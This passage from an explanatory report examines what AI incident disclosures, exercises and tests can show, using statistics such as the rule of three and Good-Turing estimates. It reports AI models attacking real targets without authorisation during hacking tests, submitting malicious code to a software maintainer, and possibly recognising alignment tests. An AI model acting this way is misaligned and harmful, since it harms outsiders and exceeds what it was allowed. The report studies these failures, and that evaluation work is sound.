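Companies listed on US stock exchanges can also disclose AI incidents in their public filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, checked whether they do. Of 1,389 incidents in the AI Incident Database, dated 2019 to 2026, they could match 307 to 21 listed American companies. They then read each company's filings from the 12 months after each incident.

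| Strongest disclosure in the filings | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Identified the incident | 4 |
| Described only a directly related legal consequence | 3 |
| Neither | 300 |

Only 1.3% of the 307 incidents (95% interval 0.4% to 3.3%) were identifiable in the filings. Filings after 278 of the incidents contained general language about the risks of AI, but only 84 of these cases had language that concerned both the technology and the kind of harm involved.

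The seven incidents that companies disclosed in any substantive way tended to have financial effects or formal legal consequences. They included a loss of about $304 million at the property company Zillow and one of about $478 million at Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi business. Chincholikar and Chawla found no evidence that companies were more likely to disclose more severe incidents, but seven cases are too few to rule this out.

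The result doesn't mean the companies broke the law. They have to tell investors what a reasonable investor would consider important, and an injury to one user may not affect the share price of a company as large as Alphabet. Alphabet and Meta account for more than half of the 307 incidents, but excluding them changes the result very little.

The sample also includes only incidents that reached the press. The database had to name a company that Chincholikar and Chawla could match to a listed American one, which excluded 243 incidents at private companies and 398 that named only generic or individual actors, such as unknown scammers. An incident that a listed company noticed, fixed and kept quiet would not be among the 307, so the study can't show how often that happens.

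Allmendinger and colleagues asked the easier question of whether a company's filings had ever mentioned the type of risk involved. Half of the 1,901 incidents involved a type of risk that the company had disclosed neither before the incident nor in its next filing. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. The filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the supply of reliable news. The researchers attribute this gap to who is harmed, since a system failure hurts the company directly, while harm spread across a society leaves no single victim who can hold the company to account.

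## What exercises and incidents can and cannot establish

Even if companies reported every AI failure, the reports would support some conclusions much better than others. The hospital's first overdose proves only that a doctor can miss a dose four lines down an answer. It does not prove claims about cause, frequency or remedy, for example that the layout caused the mistake, that it happens about once a month, or that moving the dose to the first line will stop it.

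| Claim | Methods that can support it | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The failure is possible | An incident, a near miss or a live drill; a tabletop exercise or wargame, if the failure lies in what people know or decide | A check that the organisers did not write the failure into the script |
| It has a certain cause | An investigation or, better, an experiment | Reruns or comparison groups that differ in one factor |
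| It has a certain frequency | Monitoring of ordinary work; a seeded-error drill, for a single barrier | A count of the occasions on which the failure could have occurred, and the share of failures that someone notices |
| A remedy works | A trial with and without the remedy | Enough cases to tell a change from chance, and a search for new failures that the remedy causes |

A single case is enough to show that a failure is possible. If one doctor using the real screen prescribes the wrong dose, that error is possible, even if she is unusually careless. A wargame may show only part of what such a claim requires. If the Blue team loosens its rules when the queue grows, real people have made that choice. But if an umpire ruled that the agent would approve four false requests, someone still has to try those requests on the agent.

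The cause of a failure is harder to establish because failures that look alike can have different causes. Anthropic took break-ins from its own hacking tests and reran parts of them with altered evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it attacked much less often. Mythos 5 kept insisting that its target was simulated. Telling Opus 4.7 that the company was real would not have helped, because it had already recognised this, so an investigation of only one model could easily have led to the wrong remedy for the other.

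### How many plays it takes

If a failure appears in a share p of plays, and the plays are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n plays is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that it never appears. When a failure appears in one play in ten, three plays have a 27% chance of revealing it (1 − 0.9³), and organisers need 29 plays for a 95% chance.

| The failure appears in | Chance of seeing it in 3 plays | Chance of seeing it in 10 plays | Plays needed for a 95% chance |
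|---|---|---|---|
| 1 play in 2 | 88% | 99.9% | 5 |
| 1 play in 10 | 27% | 65% | 29 |
| 1 play in 100 | 3% | 10% | 299 |
| 1 play in 1,000 | 0.3% | 1% | 2,995 |

A handful of plays is therefore a good way to find common failures but will very likely miss rare ones. Designers use the same formula when they test new products with users, and MeasuringU, a company that studies such tests, considers the results in the ten-person column decent for a small study. In a hospital, the rare failures may be the lethal ones, which is a reason to spend part of the budget on structured analysis or on thousands of games between AI players.

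The formula can mislead when some failures are much more common than others. In 1993 Jakob Nielsen and Thomas Landauer recommended testing a product with five people. According to MeasuringU's *Sample Sizes for Usability Studies*, they averaged 11 studies and found that a problem had a 31% chance of affecting each person, so five people should reveal about 85% of the problems. But suppose half the problems affect 52% of people and the other half affect 10%. The average is still 31%, yet five people would find 97% of the common problems and only 41% of the rare ones, or 69% altogether. Such studies also tend to overstate the average, because they leave out the problems that every participant missed.

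Independence is the assumption that matters most, and exercises often violate it. Suppose the hospital plays its tabletop scenario three times with the same night team. A nurse who believes on Monday that the supplier watches the agent will still believe it on Wednesday, unless Monday's discussion corrected her. If it did, Wednesday's play tests a better-informed team. If the three plays are bound to go the same way, they have a 10% chance of revealing the failure, not the 27% they would have if they were independent. Using three different teams reduces this problem but doesn't remove it if one person trained them all.

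### When nothing goes wrong

Researchers can also use the formula to work out how common a failure might be if they have never seen it. They solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p, the failure rate at which n clean trials in a row would have only a 5% chance. The answer is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Medical researchers call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The approximation is good above about 30 trials. With ten trials, it gives 30%, while the exact limit is 26%.

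Sixty nights without an overdose would therefore let the hospital be 95% confident that the rate is below about 5% a night, which still allows 18 nights with an overdose each year. With only a few plays of a wargame, the limit is too high to be much use. Half of all such groups might still make a blunder that none of RAND's four groups made in the Robot Insurgency scenario, since the exact limit for four trials is 53%. MeasuringU's *How Many People Do You Need to See Trip on Your Carpet* points out that a small sample can prove that a problem exists, but it takes a very large one to show convincingly that it doesn't.

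When a trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them, and how many patients the researchers followed and for how long. Both answers also affect the hospital's limit. If the hospital's observers notice only half of all overdoses, the limit doubles to about 6/n, or 10% a night. If the 60 nights involved six teams that each behaved the same way every time, the hospital has closer to six trials than 60, and the limit rises to 39%.

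The true rate could be zero, so the limit is not an estimate of it. Drug companies still use the limit when a side effect that no trial patient had later appears in voluntary reports. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the regulatory guidance is to take the frequency from the rule of three rather than calculate it from the reports. The rule can make a rare side effect look more common than it is. A hospital that has 12 near-miss reports and doesn't know how many near misses went unreported is in a similar position. It would do better to quote a cautious limit from its drills than to divide 12 by the number of prescriptions.

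### Failures nobody has seen yet

The rule of three deals with a failure somebody has already thought of. Investigators can estimate how much remains undiscovered from the number of failure modes that have turned up exactly once. Alan Turing devised this method while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953.

Suppose the hospital has run 200 drills, and 40 of them each produced one failure. Staff sort the failures into 12 modes, six of which they have seen only once. The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next failure will be of a new mode by dividing the number of modes seen once by the number of failures, which gives 6/40 = 15%. The reasoning is that if we removed one of the 40 failures at random, there would be a 6 in 40 chance that its mode did not appear among the other 39. The chance that the next *drill* produces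 a new mode is lower, at 6/200 = 3%, because most drills produce no failure.

The estimate doesn't show how many failure modes remain. The missing 15% could be one fairly common failure that happened not to appear, or 100 very rare ones, and any of them could be deadly. The estimate also covers only failures that drills of that kind can reveal. If every mode has turned up several times, the estimate is zero, so these drills have probably stopped revealing new failures and the hospital should try another method.

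With only 40 failures, the figure is also imprecise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which adapts the method to facts that rarely appear in AI models' training data, restates a guarantee for n independent samples. With at least 95% probability, the estimate lies within 1/n + 2.42√(ln 80 / n) of the true value. For 40 failures that margin is 83 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful, and narrowing it to ten points would take about 2,600 failures. The guarantee covers the worst case, and the error is usually far smaller. Even so, the hospital should treat 15% as a sign that there is more to find, not as a measurement.

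The samples must also come from a source that stays the same. An update to the agent can add new failure modes, and organisers who keep repeating a favourite scenario will see each of its failures several times, which lowers the estimate without making the list more complete. The estimate also depends on what counts as a mode, so analysts should agree on the categories before they count. If they merge a missed kidney dose and a missed liver dose, each seen once, the number of modes seen once falls from six to four and the estimate from 15% to 10%.

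*STADS* (2018), which treats software errors as a biologist would treat undiscovered species, extends the method to searches that have found no errors. Testers record every distinct behaviour of the program, harmless or not. A new kind of error would be a new behaviour, so the chance of seeing a new kind of error can't exceed the chance of seeing a new behaviour. Organisers of the dealer game could record each team's course of action in the same way. If three courses of action occurred only once in 60 plays, the next play would have about a 5% chance of producing a new one, and at most that chance of producing a new kind of failure. This limit holds only if the categories are fine enough that any new kind of failure would count as a new course of action.

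### Ten runs in 122

AISI's July 2026 incident shows how easy it is to calculate a precise rate that means little. Unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of the 122 runs (8%), but AISI was testing seven models, and Anthropic reports that nine of those ten were runs of Mythos 5. The intervals below use the Wilson method, as did those for the pharmacists' planted errors.

| | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
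|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All models | 122 | 10 | 8% | 5% to 14% |

The 8% figure is a pooled rate that depends on how many runs each model got, and no model in the test is known to have that rate. If AISI had run the five other models another 100 times without incident, the pooled rate would have dropped to 4.5%, although no agent would have behaved any better.

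Pooling also makes the five models with no incidents look safer than their individual records justify. If their 44 runs were divided equally, each model had about nine, and a model with no incidents in nine runs could still have a true incident rate of 28%. That is higher than the rate measured for Mythos 5, so any one model's record is poor evidence that it is safer.

The runs were not fully independent either, because later agents used accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left in public. Some of the ten runs may therefore have gone wrong because an earlier one did, and the true intervals are wider than those in the table. Red Sky Alliance reports that AISI describes its figure as a count, not a rate.

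The 21% figure comes from a hacking test with open internet access and no safeguards, so it does not measure how often Mythos 5 attacks outsiders in ordinary use. The institute says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

Later tests of the same behaviour show how much a rate depends on the test. Mythos 5's rate was 60% in Järviniemi and colleagues' simulated scenarios, but about 80% in a simulation that Anthropic based on its own incidents. For the newer Opus 5, the rates were 1% and roughly 30%. The two tests count different actions, so both results could be right. Mythos 5 did far worse than Opus 5 in both tests. A comparison between models in the same test is more likely to hold elsewhere than either model's rate.

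Dividing by too large a number would be just as misleading. Anthropic's four break-ins involved seven runs, four of which attacked the same target, and the company searched 481 million transcripts. Seven in 481 million makes the risk look very low, but the agents in most of those transcripts were not trying to hack anything. The right denominator would be the number of runs in which an agent had a hacking task and an open connection.

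### Players who know it is a game

External validity is the degree to which a finding holds outside the setting that produced it. The Blue team in the dealer game knows that no patient will die if it loosens the rules, so it may loosen them sooner than it would at work. It also knows that observers are taking notes, which may make it stricter. Nobody can tell from the game alone which effect is stronger. To find out, the hospital would have to compare the team's decisions in the game with those the same people make on ordinary nights when the queue is long.

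An AI model's beliefs about an exercise can distort the result in either direction. A model that believes its surroundings are simulated may attack because it thinks nobody can get hurt, which makes the test overstate the danger. The test can also understate the danger if the model behaves well because it suspects its own conduct is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues looked for both beliefs in the models' reasoning. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it recognised this purpose 45% of the time. It may have suspected a test without mentioning it, or it may have recognised the purpose only when asked.

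The gap between words and actions, which limits every tabletop exercise, also appeared in models other than Mythos 5. Six of the seven models questioned often went ahead with the attack in situations where they had said it would harm a real person. The result depends partly on the wording, since a simpler question about whether the maintainer was real produced a clear gap in only three models. An agent's answers in an interview are therefore limited evidence of how it will act, as is a pharmacist's statement that she would check all 64 prescriptions.

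A scenario also reflects its designer's beliefs, and umpires add their own with every ruling. Kollars and Schechter warn that a wargame which presents cyberspace as the only place where anything happens will skew play towards it, and that a designer who simplifies the setting may leave out a new development that would have changed the result. Wrong figures for what a cyber weapon can do may make players over- or underconfident in it. In a game set in a hospital, a designer who thinks of AI failures as attacks will include an attacker, such as a dealer, and the players will spend the game defending the hospital against attack.

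These problems affect some findings more than others, depending on what produced them. If the exercise reveals that nobody reads an inbox at night, that finding also holds outside the exercise. The queue's effect on the Blue team depends on the pressure the players felt, which was probably milder than on a real ward, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. The turn on which the team gave in depends on the umpire, the dice and the people in the room, so it has no value as a forecast.

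### Exercises before disasters

Real disasters sometimes provide a check on exercises. In July 2004, FEMA brought about 300 officials together in Louisiana to plan for a fictional Hurricane Pam. In the scenario, the storm pushed water over the levees around New Orleans, flooded the city and drove more than a million people from their homes. Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans 13 months later.

The exercise showed officials that a disaster like Katrina was possible, but it greatly overestimated the deaths. Its planners expected about 60,000, while Katrina killed fewer than 2,000 people. Much of the difference probably comes from the scenario's assumption that only about a third of residents would leave before the storm, when in reality the great majority did. The flooding also differed from the scenario because floodwalls collapsed as well as overflowing. An official who had treated the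 exercise as a forecast would have prepared for far too many deaths.

The response failed in places that the exercise had covered. Participants left Baton Rouge with plans that still needed work, the organisers postponed some follow-up meetings for lack of money, and congressional investigators later found that officials had applied only some of the lessons. But Louisiana officials said that parts of the plan, such as the search and rescue arrangements, had helped.

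From January to August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise that simulated a new influenza virus arriving from China. In the scenario, 110 million Americans fell ill and 586,000 died. A draft report that October described confusion over which federal agency was in charge, and found that the country could not quickly produce enough protective equipment and other medical supplies. By the following spring, COVID-19 had exposed the same weaknesses.

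The exercise used a flu virus, though, and the United States already had flu tests, antiviral drugs and vaccine factories. The scenario was therefore unlikely to prompt anyone to ask what would happen if the government's first test kits for an unfamiliar virus didn't work properly, as happened in February 2020. The test kit problem was a failure to foresee, while the mask shortage was a failure to act that began long before the exercise. The government had used up much of its mask stockpile in the 2009 flu pandemic and never fully replaced it, and nobody could have built new factories in the few weeks between the draft report and the first cases.

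Officials who failed to foresee a problem need more varied scenarios and different participants in their exercises. If they knew about the problem but failed to act, another exercise will only find the same gap again. For example, if a hospital's tabletop exercise finds the unread inbox in March and a patient dies because of it in September, the exercise worked but management failed to fix the problem. A dated list of findings, with the name of the person responsible for each, would let an investigator tell which kind of failure occurred.

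Millennium Challenge 2002 is the hardest of the three to judge. This American exercise cost about $250 million and involved 13,500 people, some in live manoeuvres and others in simulations. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red. He sent orders by motorcycle messenger so that Blue could not intercept them, then attacked Blue's fleet with missiles and small boats, sinking 16 ships in the simulation. The organisers restored the fleet and later restricted what Red could do, and Van Riper stepped down as commander in protest.

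The organisers had a reasonable argument for refloating the ships. Thousands of troops were waiting to practise later stages of the operation, and stopping in the first days would have wasted the money. Defenders of the exercise also argue that the simulation put the ships unrealistically close to shore and handled their defences poorly. Restarting a game after an upset is good practice if the report keeps both results. The restrictions are harder to defend. The command acknowledged in its own final report that they had ensured a Blue victory, so the victory could not show that Blue's new methods worked.

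Red's attack showed that a commander could avoid electronic eavesdropping with very old technology. Whether a real fleet would have lost 16 ships depends on how accurately the simulation represented missile defences, which engineers would have to assess. The invasion of Iraq seven months later didn't settle this, because a later event can test an exercise only where the two resemble each other, and Iraq attempted no attack like Red's.

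People remember these exercises because something dramatic happened during them or soon afterwards, which makes them a selected sample. Suppose governments run 1,000 exercises, and each imagines a disaster that has a 1% chance of happening within two years. About ten will look prophetic, even if the organisers chose the disasters at random. To find out how well exercises anticipate real problems, researchers would need to list the exercises before anyone knew what would happen, then count the predicted gaps that real events confirmed, the predicted gaps that never mattered, and the problems that no exercise had predicted.

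### From a surprise to a test

A surprising result becomes more reliable as people test it in different ways, and each step deals with a different doubt about it.

| Step | The missed kidney dose (invented) | The attack on the software maintainer |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | A doctor prescribes the dose on the first line | Mythos 5 submits malicious code to a real project |
| Stated hypothesis | Doctors in a hurry act on the first line | The model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue |
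| Controlled experiment | Randomly chosen doctors see one of two layouts | Researchers edit the facts in front of the model and rerun it |
| Repeatable test | Software rejects any answer that doesn't open with this patient's dose | Each new model goes through 100 simulated scenarios |
| Monitoring in use | The pharmacy compares prescriptions with the adviser's full answers | Live monitors watch agents as they work |

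A hypothesis is useful only if it could turn out to be wrong. "Doctors don't read carefully" is a poor one because it fits almost any result. A better one is "Doctors with a second patient waiting will prescribe the first-line dose more often than doctors without one". Results could contradict it, and it makes clear that the organisers should vary whether a second patient is waiting.

The experiment usually has to be larger than an exercise. If 20% of doctors prescribe the wrong dose with the old layout and 10% with the new one, the hospital needs about 200 cases with each layout for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It will need more cases if each doctor handles ten, because cases handled by the same doctor are not independent. The hospital should also record whether the new layout leads doctors to miss something else, such as a warning that used to be on the first line.

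AISI did not run the experiment with people in its work on its incident. Software played the maintainer, so the 60% figure for Mythos 5 is a rate of attempts, and it is not known how many human maintainers would accept the code. Researchers could find out by asking volunteer maintainers to review a mix of honest and malicious contributions to a dummy project, with and without fake accounts pressing for approval.

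The repeatable test has already proved useful. AISI ran it on GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released the model. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported more unsanctioned attack activity than in GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Anthropic added a hacking challenge with no permitted solution to its own pre-release tests, after admitting that its existing tests had given no sign of misbehaviour this serious. But such a test covers only one failure mode, and a developer can train a model to pass it. The hospital's supplier, for example, could pass a test on kidney doses by putting every dose on the first line, and bury the allergy warnings.

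It is often hardest to show that a remedy works when the failure is rare. If Mythos 5's rate stayed at 21%, there would be less than a 5% chance of 13 clean runs in a row, so that result would be fair evidence of improvement under the same conditions. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in one run in 35, the same evidence would take 104 clean runs. Some remedies can be tested more directly. By October, AISI had introduced tighter internet controls and live monitoring and resumed most of its evaluations, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Staff can test the network controls simply by trying to reach forbidden sites from inside a test machine, without waiting for an agent to misbehave.

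Testing a remedy on the incident that inspired it is a weaker check than testing it on one its designers have never seen. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its break-ins, and that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth. The results are encouraging, but the company already knew what the attacks looked like. It would learn more by testing the monitors on unfamiliar incidents from other companies.

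A simple before-and-after comparison can also make a remedy look more effective than it is. Suppose a ward averages three wrong doses a month and changes its screen after a month with seven. The next month will probably be better whether or not the new screen helps, because seven was unusually bad luck. Changing the screen on half the wards, chosen at random, and comparing them with the rest would help distinguish the screen's effect from luck.

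Only monitoring the software in use can show how often the failure happens on the wards, and it must sample cases that raised no alarm as well as those that did. If a pharmacist checks 200 randomly chosen prescriptions that the software passed and finds nothing wrong, the rate of missed errors among all the prescriptions it passed is probably below 1.5%. If she finds a wrong dose, it may come from a different failure, one in which the doctor read the whole answer and followed it exactly.
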